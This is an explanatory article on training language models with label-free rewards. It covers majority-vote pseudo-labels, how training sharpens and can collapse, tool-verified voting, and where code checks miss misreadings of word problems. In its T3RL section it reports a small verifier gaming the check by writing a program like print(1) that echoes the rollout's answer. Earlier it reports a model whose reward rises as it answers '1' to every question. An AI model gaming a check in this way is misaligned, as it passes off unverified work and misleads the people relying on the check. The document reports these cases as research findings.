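# Reasoning that code and proof checkers cannot cover, and what training on checkable problems does to language models

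## Training language models without answer keys

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to a list of probabilities. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. Many then add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a scoring rule rewards the good attempts. Much of the recent gain in mathematics and programming came from this second stage, partly because a computer can often check the work in those subjects.

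A program can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408, and a proof checker can confirm that a formal proof follows the rules of logic. Neither can confirm that the model understood the question or correctly identified which lines meet in a diagram, that an argument in plain English is valid, or that the assumptions behind an estimate are sensible. If training rewards only what a machine can check, its effect on these other kinds of reasoning depends first on how the training works.

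### The training loop

The algorithm has the model answer each problem several times. Each complete answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A reward function gives each rollout a numerical score. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the high-scoring rollouts more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. It repeats this process with a new batch of problems at each step, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

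When somebody has already worked out the right answer, the reward can be very simple. In the notation of *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) and many other papers it is

reward = 1[answer = reference]

where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The comparison usually tolerates differences of format, so that 0.5 matches 1/2. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. For programming problems, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the standard set-up, a suite of tests takes the place of the reference answer.

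The most common algorithm at present, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. If two rollouts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the right rollouts more likely, because each scores 0.75 above the average, and makes the wrong ones less likely, though less strongly, because each scores only 0.25 below it. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem on that step. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, with a weight β that keeps the model closer to that copy when it is larger.

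### What a program or a proof checker confirms

An executable check runs a program or solver and compares its output with the model's answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of all multiples of 7 below 100 may reason its way to 735. One line of code adds the same numbers and gets 735, so the model earns its reward without anyone supplying an answer key. Checking can also be far easier than solving. Finding the integral of a function is often hard, but a computer can quickly test a proposed integral at a few points. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) see this gap in difficulty as a major resource for training.

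A formal check works on proofs. In Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, a user can write

`theorem onePlusOne : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The part before `:=` is the statement, and the part after it is the proof, which here calculates both sides and checks that they agree. Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error, and a small core program called the kernel makes the final check. As *What is the kernel?* explains, a reader has to trust only the kernel, however messy or unreliable the search for the proof was. But according to the Lean reference manual, a check by Lean's own re-checking tool is meaningful only if one believes the formal statement of the theorem. For example, a correct proof that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't show that the problem called for adding one and one.

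### Voting in place of an answer key

Reference answers cost money, and for new or very hard problems nobody may have them. Label-free training is reinforcement learning on problems that come without any. The best-known version comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, who let the model's own rollouts vote. If the rollouts for a problem end in the answers a₁, …, a_N, then

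pseudo-label ŷ = the answer a for which Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] is largest

reward for rollout i = 1[aᵢ = ŷ]

The algorithm treats the most frequent answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that ends in it. In the main experiments, the algorithm used 64 rollouts to choose each problem's pseudo-label and trained on 32 of them.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after training on the competition's own questions without their answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. After training, a typical single answer from the model was right more often than the original model's vote over 64 answers, even though the model had learned from such votes.

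Part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation is what they call a lucky hit, where a wrong pseudo-label still gives a rollout the correct reward. Suppose the true answer is 7 and eight rollouts give 3, 5, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 20. The majority vote makes 5 the pseudo-label, which is wrong, but six of the eight rollouts still receive a reward of 0, as they would with a true answer key. On the AIME problems, the pseudo-label was right only 37 per cent of the time at the start, while 92 per cent of the individual rewards were right. The 92 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the errors fall on the rollouts that GRPO reinforces. With a true key, all eight rollouts in the example would score 0 and GRPO would leave the model unchanged, whereas the vote pushes it towards 5.

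Voting also requires problems for which software can extract a final answer from each rollout and decide which answers are the same. This is easy when a solution ends with a number in a box. But two correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a single sentence, and two sensible estimates of a city's water use will probably differ, so counting identical answers produces no winner. He et al. note that many general tasks have no suitable voting rule. Some methods loosen the requirement by grouping answers that mean the same thing, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports EMPO does, but the answers must still be short and definite enough to group.

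### What the vote does to a single problem

He and colleagues worked out where majority voting leads if one follows it to the end. Let p be the probability that a rollout finishes with the majority answer. For a fixed reward r and a penalty of weight β, the best possible model has a known form: take the probability of each rollout, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Rollouts with the majority answer have r = 1 and gain a factor of e^(1/β). All the others have r = 0 and keep a factor of 1. The new probability of the majority answer is therefore

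p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the first round gives 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.40), or about 0.80. A second round, starting from the resulting model, gives 0.92. A smaller β makes the change in each round larger, so at β = 0.5 a single round gives 0.92.

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the model gives only two different answers, one of them correct. The table shows, in order, the share of correct rollouts when the 60 per cent majority is right, when it is wrong, and when it is wrong but the reward comes from a true answer key.

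| Source of the reward | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, majority right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Vote, majority wrong | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Answer key, majority wrong | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Real training is slower than this because each update moves the model only part of the way from p to p′. He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1, with the remaining gap shrinking geometrically, as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes some real progress. They call the process sharpening, since the model ends up certain of whatever it already favoured. When they trained on four single problems with 1,024 rollouts each, the winning answer never changed and reached between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent of rollouts within 50 steps. In one of the four, it started at 6.6 per cent, which was enough to win because it only had to be more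 common than any other answer, not a majority.

### From early gains to collapse

For full training runs, He and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with the voting reward matched or beat training with the true answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of rollouts, and tried four other rewards also based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every setting eventually degraded. The most stable combination lasted for about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data, before it also collapsed.

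They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, basing the reward on its confidence in its own text rather than on a vote. In 22 runs, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such a collapse in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Their copy of the same model drifted towards answering "1" to every question. Accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, roughly the share of problems whose answer was 1, while the average reward climbed from 1.35 to almost 2. Voting alone cannot reverse this, because once all the rollouts agree, none scores above or below the group average and the updates stop. To prevent the collapse, they blocked the training signal on the words of the final answer, so that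 it could act only on the reasoning before them. This kept training stable and brought the results close to those from training with true answers, although the reward still came from how often the model's own answers agreed.

The single-problem picture is incomplete because it doesn't explain how a model can outperform the source of its training answers. He et al. themselves found results that are hard to reconcile with it. The model did not collapse when trained on only 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems chosen because almost every initial majority answer was wrong improved scores on other benchmarks.

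*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives the best account so far of why wrong labels can do so little harm. All problems share one set of parameters, and each update adds up the gradients from a whole batch. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update moved the model towards the right answer on 82 per cent of them. This happens because the gradients from wrong votes point in scattered directions and largely cancel, while those from right votes have a direction in common.

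On this account, the effect of the errors depends on whether they too share a direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted about a fifth of a set of correct rewards. When they chose which rewards to corrupt at random, the expected update pointed the same way as before. When they instead corrupted the rewards for the longest correct rollouts and the shortest incorrect ones, agreement with the true direction dropped to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 31 per cent of the rewards corrupted by the same rule, the update pointed slightly backwards.

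This is a real objection to the more pessimistic reading of the sharpening theorem, but it has limits. The runs were short and used only one model, and training with true answers still worked better. On MATH-500, a standard test set, accuracy when voting over 64 answers rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with pseudo-labels and to 84.5 per cent with true ones. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail where a model has the same misconception about many problems. A habit of misreading one type of question would be an example, but they did not test for one.

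### Two ways for a majority to be wrong

A vote can go wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model really does favour a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for the simple case of a problem with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is correct. If ρ is above one half, the model's true favourite is the right answer, and a wrong vote is bad luck. If ρ is below one half, the favourite itself is wrong. Set B = 0 in the first case and B = 1 in the second, and let V be the probability that a vote of m rollouts misses the favourite. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

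U = B + (1 − 2B)·V, with V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If ρ = 0.6, the bound puts the chance of a wrong label at no more than 28 per cent with 64 rollouts and no more than 0.6 per cent with 256. If ρ = 0.4, the same arithmetic puts that chance at no less than 72 per cent with 64 rollouts and no less than 99.4 per cent with 256. More rollouts reduce sampling error, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, they make a wrong label more likely. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a similar bound for any number of possible answers, which also applies only when the correct answer is already the most common one.

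Wang and colleagues' experiments show both effects. On one set of competition problems, increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 to 64 made the pseudo-labels steadier and training smoother. On the 2025 AIME, almost all of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pseudo-labels were wrong at the start. They stayed wrong throughout training, while agreement among the rollouts rose towards 100 per cent and accuracy fell to zero.

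How often the most popular answer is wrong depends heavily on the model. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) ran the same voting method on models of several sizes. A model with seven billion parameters improved from 58.2 to 73.6 on MATH-500, almost matching the 73.8 it reached when trained with true answers. A model with half a billion parameters fell from 23.4 to 0.0, although training with true answers would have raised it to 33.8. Early in training, the smaller model's rollouts for a problem often included no correct answer, so the vote could not select one. Stronger models still have this problem, but on harder questions.

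The votes alone can't show whether the majority is right, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that, in general, only supervision from outside the model can expose a wrong majority. Looking at training, He and colleagues reach the same conclusion. A compiler or a proof checker applies the same standard however much the model changes, so its verdicts don't drift with the model's preferences.

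Their own trial of the idea is less clear-cut. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded solutions that the model judged correct when asked to check them. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. But the model was still the judge, and Countdown questions are already arithmetic, so there is no wording to misread. Other researchers have used a program's output to help decide which answer wins the vote. But when a problem is stated in ordinary words, someone has to write that program first, often the same model that wrote the solution.

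## What agreement between a written solution and a program shows

### Letting the computer do the arithmetic

Researchers first had models write such programs because the models were bad at arithmetic. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model turn each word problem into a short Python program, which a Python interpreter ran to get the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 65.6 per cent of the problems when it reasoned in words and 72.0 per cent when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues also made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. On GSM-Hard, the model solved 23.1 per cent in words and 61.2 per cent with programs. They compared the written reasoning for 25 questions in both versions and found it nearly the same in 16, so the large numbers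 had mostly caused errors in arithmetic rather than in reasoning.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had much the same idea at the same time and measured an average gain of about 12 per cent over written reasoning on eight datasets. To illustrate why programs help, they note that a model that gets each addition right 90 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 50 in a row right, while a program can do them all in a short loop.

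Gao and colleagues say that the interpreter guarantees a correct answer only if the model writes the program's steps correctly.

### The stages of a solution

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a problem about a flower bed. Pat's bed is 111 feet long. Her flowers grow 12 inches wide, so she has to leave 1.5 feet between every plant. She already owns 17 flowers and can buy more for $6 each. How much will she spend to fill the bed? The model answered in three formats: reasoning in words, a single program, and code that it wrote and ran one step at a time. It consistently gave about $162 in all three.

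That answer follows if each plant takes up 2.5 feet, 1 for the flower and 1.5 for the gap, so that 44 plants fit and Pat buys 27. The official answer, $342, follows if each plant takes up only 1.5 feet, so that 74 fit and Pat buys 57. Kutakh accepts the official answer and blames the model's understanding, but allows that the problem itself may be at fault. Taken literally, the problem gives a third answer, $168, because the last plant needs no gap after it, and 45 plants with 44 gaps fill exactly 45 + 66 = 111 feet. Python can do the arithmetic correctly for all three answers.

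A solution checked by a program goes through five stages. The modelling step turns the described situation into the quantities, relations and assumptions used in the calculation.

| Stage | Example of an error | What an executable check can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | Taking 17 as the number of flowers to buy | A difference between two readings, if there are two |
| Modelling step | Leaving a gap after the last plant | A difference between two models, if there are two |
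| Translation into code | Typing 11 for 111, or using a variable that does not exist | A crash, or a mismatch with the written answer |
| Execution | Writing 27 × 6 = 152 in the written solution | A mismatch with the program's output |
| Comparison | Treating "$162" and "162.00" as different answers | Nothing, because this stage delivers the verdict |

Errors in translating a solution into code can make a check reject good work. *eMoT* (2026), which describes a system that solves problems in words and in code, includes a case where the mathematics was sound but the program failed because of a mismatched variable name. Crashes like this are easy to notice, but a faulty program can also run normally and return a wrong number. Most of the faulty programs in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which sorts the mistakes that a set of mostly small models made when answering word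 problems in code, failed this way. Most of the rest had undefined names or syntax errors, or returned nothing.

A check's coverage is the share of steps in a piece of reasoning where it could reveal an error. In the $162 solution, the model makes five decisions: to add the gap to the width of a flower, to divide the length of the bed by the result, to round down, to subtract the flowers Pat owns, and to multiply by the price. It also does four calculations: 1 + 1.5, 111 ÷ 2.5, 44 − 17 and 27 × 6. If the program copies the five decisions, running it can expose errors only in the four calculations, so coverage is 4/9, or 44 per cent. If someone writes the program from the question without seeing the solution, a mistake in any of the nine steps could produce a mismatch, so coverage rises to 100 per cent. A mistake can still go undetected, because the solution and the program may both contain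 it.

### Which errors remain

Once a program does the arithmetic, running it again won't find most of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In 47 per cent of them, the program used the wrong values, usually because the model had picked the wrong number out of the table or text. In 33 per cent, the values were right but the program did the wrong calculation, and in 15 per cent both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5 per cent to be correct after all.

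Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reached the same division by asking which problems a model solves better when it writes out its reasoning. They call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal version. A planning stage turns the question q into a formal expression S = f(q), and an execution stage produces the answer solve(S). "What is 12 × 4?" is symbolic, but a question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day is not, because there is no agreed formal system for expressing it.

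Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of model performance with and without written reasoning from 110 papers, and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, writing out the reasoning improved scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95 per cent of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The researchers then had models write a formal plan and compared ways of carrying it out. Passing the plan to an interpreter or a logic solver usually worked better than having the model work through it in words. Much of the benefit of written reasoning therefore came from carrying out steps that a program usually handles better. The models were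 told to reason step by step, so the results leave open how far heavier training could extend the benefit.

Newer models make few arithmetic mistakes on easy problems, so code helps them less. Kutakh tested this on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which takes GSM8K questions and changes the names and numbers. Each row of the table gives accuracy on the original and modified problems, then the percentage of problems the model got right only in the original version.

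| Format | Original | Modified | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.8 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
| Code written and run step by step | 96.4 | 95.0 | 2.5 |

The differences in the last column could easily be chance (p = 0.096), and the significance test treats the three formats as independent samples even though they used the same problems. Kutakh tested only one model, which may also have seen the dataset in training. These results don't show that code makes models worse, but the large advantage that Gao and colleagues found in 2022 is gone on problems of this kind.

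The individual problems are more informative than the averages. In one, the task is to find how many hours a week Mike spends writing to his pen pals. The step-by-step code gave 6 hours on all eight copies of the original problem, apparently because it counted letters received as well as letters sent. The other two formats gave the correct answer, 3, every time. In another problem, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the cannoli he bought or all those he now has. On 11 modified versions, both kinds of code failed nine times and reasoning in words failed twice. So the same model can interpret a problem differently in words and in code, and comparing the answers would reveal this. With the flower bed, all the formats used the same interpretation, so comparing their answers would not have revealed an error.

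### Giving verified answers more votes

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of comparison into label-free training. Their method, T3RL, keeps the majority vote of Zuo and colleagues but gives extra votes to rollouts that a program confirms. For each rollout i with final answer aᵢ, a second model, the verifier, receives the problem and the rollout and writes a Python program. An interpreter runs it and returns an output tᵢ. Then

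vᵢ = 1[tᵢ = aᵢ]

wᵢ = ω if vᵢ = 1, and 1 if vᵢ = 0

pseudo-label ỹ = the answer a for which Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[aᵢ = a] is largest

As before, every rollout that ends in the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1.

Suppose that six of ten rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. A plain vote picks 12. If the programs confirm two of the 15s and none of the 12s, and each confirmed answer counts as ω = 5 votes, then 15 has 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 votes against 6 and becomes the pseudo-label. All three rollouts that answered 15 receive the reward, including the unconfirmed one.

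If the programs confirm no rollout, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to plain majority voting. The same happens if they confirm every rollout, since multiplying all the votes by ω doesn't change the winner. T3RL therefore offers no more protection than majority voting on a problem with nothing to compute.

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7 per cent before training, 15.8 after training with plain voting and 20.8 after training with T3RL. The AIME has only 30 problems, so T3RL's gain over plain voting is one and a half problems, averaged over 16 evaluations. On MATH-500, T3RL scored 74.6 and plain voting 73.0, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But T3RL beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Liao and colleagues tried, which would be very unlikely if it were no better than plain voting.

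Running the programs accounts for only part of this improvement. When the verifier judged rollouts without executing any code, the AIME score was 18.3, halfway to 20.8. The stage at which the program is used also matters. When Liao and colleagues let the model being trained call Python during its own rollouts and took a majority vote over the results, it performed worse than with ordinary voting. They think mistakes in using the tool became mixed up with mistakes in reasoning, and the vote reinforced both.

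The verifier was not very good. Its verdicts were correct 73.2 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent of the rollouts it passed were correct, and it passed only 51.5 per cent of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 13 per cent of all rollouts were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been right about 87 per cent of the time. The verdicts still carried some information, since 25 per cent of the rollouts that passed were correct, compared with about 9 per cent of those that failed.

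This explains why the size of ω matters. Giving verified rollouts extra votes treats verification as weak evidence that they are correct, and values of ω from 2 to 10 gave similar results. If ω is so large that only verified rollouts count, training loses about half of the correct rollouts and relies on a group in which three out of four are wrong. Liao and colleagues found that this hard filtering worked less reliably than moderate weights.

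When the verifier was a model with only half a billion parameters, it often skipped the calculation, copied the rollout's answer into a program such as `print(1)` and ran that. The output matched the answer, so the rollout passed, even though the check covered none of the solution. With this verifier, the average score across three benchmarks was 14.3 per cent, below the 15.7 per cent from plain voting.

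T3RL did far better on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. Writing "true" for a knight, the verifier turns these claims into A = not B and B = (A differs from B). Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, finds that A is a knave and B a knight. The model scored 52.1 per cent on such puzzles before training, 48.6 after plain voting and 78.5 after T3RL. This is probably because the puzzles are almost in formal language already. Each sentence corresponds to one constraint, and translating it does not require picturing a physical scene.

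### What agreement proves

How much agreement shows depends on where the program's reading of the problem comes from. Here "reading" includes the modelling step. For example, suppose a model reads a problem correctly 70 per cent of the time. Whether or not its reading is correct, it completes the written calculation for that reading correctly 90 per cent of the time, and it writes and runs a correct program for it 95 per cent of the time. The written answer alone is then right 0.70 × 0.90 = 63 per cent of the time.

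Now suppose that the written solution and the program share one reading. They agree when both carry it out correctly, which happens 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of the time whether the reading is right or wrong. Therefore

P(right | agree) = (0.70 × 0.855) / (0.70 × 0.855 + 0.30 × 0.855) = 0.70

The 0.855 cancels. Agreement has removed the calculation errors, which accounts for the rise from 63 to 70, but misreadings are as common among the agreed answers as they were at the start. A better interpreter or a more careful programmer would not change that. Agreement also doesn't catch facts about the world that both versions leave out, such as the offcuts when someone saws short planks from longer ones.

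If instead the program's author reads the problem independently, and there is only one way to misread it, both readings are right with probability 0.70² = 0.49 and both are wrong in the same way with probability 0.30² = 0.09. The execution terms cancel again, and

P(right | agree) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

The table adds two further cases. All figures are percentages.

| Where the program's reading comes from | Problems with agreement | Agreed answers that are right |
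|---|---|---|
| Always the written solution | 86 | 70 |
| The written solution half the time, otherwise a fresh reading | 68 | 75 |
| Always a fresh reading, one possible misreading | 50 | 84 |
| Always a fresh reading, three equally likely misreadings | 44 | 94 |

Agreement between the written solution and the program is more convincing when the two are independent, but it is also less common. If the model reads each problem afresh for each answer and there is one possible misreading, the two answers match on only half of the problems. A trainer who discards the rest loses many that the model solved correctly.

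Independence also stops helping once the misreading is more common than the correct reading. If the model reads a problem correctly 40 per cent of the time, two independent readings that agree are correct 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single reading. Agreement favours the more common reading, as repeated voting does in the sharpening theorem of He and colleagues.

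These figures assume that two slips in calculation never give the same wrong number, that a misreading never leads to the right answer by luck, that the model reads equally well in both formats, and that every problem is equally hard to read. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the model reads half of the problems correctly every time and the other half correctly 40 per cent of the time. The average is still 70 per cent, but when two independent readings agree, they are right only 76 per cent of the time instead of 84, because the misreadings are concentrated in the same problems. Real problems probably do vary like this, so 84 per cent is optimistic even for independent readings.

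T3RL falls between a shared reading of the problem and an independent one. Liao and colleagues instruct the verifier not to assume that the rollout is right, and to recompute the answer from the problem statement where possible, using the rollout only as a hint. But the verifier receives the whole rollout, including its interpretation of the problem and its final answer. The half-billion-parameter verifier shows how strongly the rollout can influence a verifier.

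Using a different model as the verifier may help. When Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B verified its own rollouts, its AIME score after training was 16.7. When a separate coding model of the same size verified them, the score was 20.8, although the coding model scored only 1.7 on the AIME by itself. The coding model's better programming could explain the gain as well as its separate reading of the problem could. Liao and colleagues did not measure how often the two models understood a problem in the same way.

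### Paraphrases and other models

If the aim is a second reading, one way to get it is to change the question. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, have a model answer each training problem in its original wording and in a paraphrase. The majority answer to the paraphrase becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and the other way round. If ŷ is the majority answer to the original and ŷ′ the majority answer to the paraphrase, then

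reward for rollout i on the original = 1[aᵢ = ŷ′]

reward for rollout i on the paraphrase = 1[a′ᵢ = ŷ]

A misreading that depends on one particular phrase will now tend to lose its reward, since the other wording won't produce it. In a second version of the method, the pseudo-label comes from a slowly updated copy of the trained model. After each step, every parameter of the copy becomes α times its old value plus (1 − α) times the trained model's value, with α close to 1. This makes it harder for a sudden mistake in the trained model to change the pseudo-label and so earn a reward. A third version combines the two.

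Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, the model scored 89.8 per cent after plain voting and 93.7 after training with paraphrases. On MATH-500 the scores were 79.8 and 81.2, and on the harder AIME they were 15.8 and 15.1. The slow copy alone and the combined version also scored slightly below plain voting there.

A paraphrase is supposed to change the words but keep the meaning, so an ambiguity or missing fact usually survives. Someone who rewrites the flower-bed problem to be about a hedge still has to say how much space to leave between the shrubs, and the question of the last gap remains. If the rewriter does remove the ambiguity, the paraphrase contains their own decision, which nobody has checked either.

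Another way is to ask a different model. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models with no shared parameters train side by side, and each receives its rewards from the other's majority vote. Yang and colleagues work out where this leads on a single problem with one right and one wrong answer. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B give the right answer. On average, p_A changes at the rate

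dp_A/dt = q(p_A) · (2V(p_B) − 1)

where q is always positive and V(p_B) is the probability that B's majority vote is right. Model A therefore improves whenever B's vote is right more than half the time, whatever A's own vote would have been. The same holds for B with the letters exchanged. If both learn at the same rate, they end up right when p_A + p_B > 1 and wrong when p_A + p_B < 1.

With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.2, ordinary voting would lead A to the right answer and B to the wrong one. If they train each other, the sum is 1.1 and both end up right. Yang and colleagues correctly present this as enlarging the region where both models succeed. But their theorem also implies that training together can make a model worse, which they do not stress. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.3, A would have reached the right answer alone, but the sum is 0.9, so training with B leads A to the wrong one.

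Agreement is useful evidence only if the models make different mistakes, and measurements suggest that models from different families do so more often. Before training, exactly one of two models from different families was right on 29 to 31 per cent of problems, compared with 19 to 25 per cent for two copies of the same model. By the end of training, the majority answers of two models agreed on 79.8 per cent of problems if they came from the same family, 68.4 per cent if they came from different families, and 60.4 per cent if one of the two from different families also trained on paraphrased questions. Over 12 runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over plain voting (0.88).

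The gains were modest. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.9 per cent over seven benchmarks after plain voting and 58.3 when it trained with a Llama model and paraphrases, slightly above the 57.9 it reached with true answers. The pairs of models that agreed least improved most, so a high rate of agreement may just mean that two models can learn little from each other.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

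Systems that use language models often treat agreement among answers as a sign that an answer is safe to accept. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) reports a large test of this practice. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family the same questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from the AIME and from GPQA, which has four options per question. For each question, Ding compared the share of answers that matched the majority with whether the majority was right.

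Consistency and correctness were only loosely correlated, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. The largest model was the most consistent, but it was among the least reliable when its answers agreed. On GPQA, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62 per cent of cases on the same questions, and was wrong in 36 per cent of them. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 per cent of the GPQA questions for every person who ran it.

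Some of this consistency came from a preference for certain option letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35 per cent of them. Agreement was still useful for saving money, because a rule that stopped sampling once a clear majority had formed used 60 per cent fewer samples with no increase in errors.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 questions wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance. In the calculation above, agreement between models from different companies therefore counts for more than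 agreement from a shared reading, but less than agreement between independent readings.

These are small numbers, and the study has other weaknesses. The students may have exchanged prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions in the main experiment, and answers are more likely to agree by accident on multiple-choice questions than on questions with a free numerical answer. According to the answer key, all four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of these, every model chose D, but the key gives B. Ding suspects that a few of the keys in GPQA are mistaken, as the official answer about Pat's flower bed may be.

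## Word problems that need everyday knowledge

Researchers in mathematics education have long distinguished between standard word problems, which need only arithmetic, and problematic ones, which also require some thought about the real situation. Sharing 36 cookies equally among 4 bags is a standard problem because a pupil can apply arithmetic directly to the numbers in the text, and nothing about cookies or bags affects the answer. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) divides problematic problems into three types.

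| Type | Example | Answer from the numbers alone | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Steve buys 4 planks of 2.5 m. How many 1 m planks can he get out of them? | 10 | 8 |
| Weird | A third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. How many is that? | 6 | 6, perhaps with a remark about unicorns |
| Non-sensical | A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain? | 36 | Nobody can tell from this |

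A contextual problem is one where everyday knowledge changes the calculation. A weird problem has an unrealistic setting, but the arithmetic still works. A non-sensical problem lacks necessary information or describes something impossible, so no calculation with the given numbers is right.

Children make these mistakes too. When the French institute IREM gave first- and second-graders the captain problem in 1980, 78 per cent combined the numbers into an age. They may well have known that the answer was absurd, but school had taught them to answer word problems with a number. Educators use the term direct translation for this shortcut, in which pupils turn keywords and numbers straight into an equation without first picturing the situation.

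### The plank problem put to a vote

Suppose Steve has four 2.5 m planks and wants to cut them into 1 m planks. He gets 4 × 2 = 8, because each long plank gives two short ones and a 0.5 m offcut, and he can't normally join two offcuts into a plank. If he had four containers holding 2.5 litres of water each, he could fill ten 1-litre bottles. The numbers are the same in both problems, so the solver needs to know that water can be combined in a way that planks normally can't.

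In Python, where `//` divides and rounds down, `4 * 2.5 // 1` gives 10 and `4 * (2.5 // 1)` gives 8. Both expressions run without error, and each result matches a written solution that makes the same assumption about the offcuts.

Suppose a model produces 64 rollouts for this problem, and T3RL, the voting method of Liao and colleagues, gives five votes to each answer that a program confirms. The counts below are invented.

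| Answer | Rollouts | Confirmed | Votes | Share before checking | Share after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (wrong) | 44 | 40 | 40 × 5 + 4 = 204 | 69% | 72% |
| 8 (right) | 20 | 15 | 15 × 5 + 5 = 80 | 31% | 28% |

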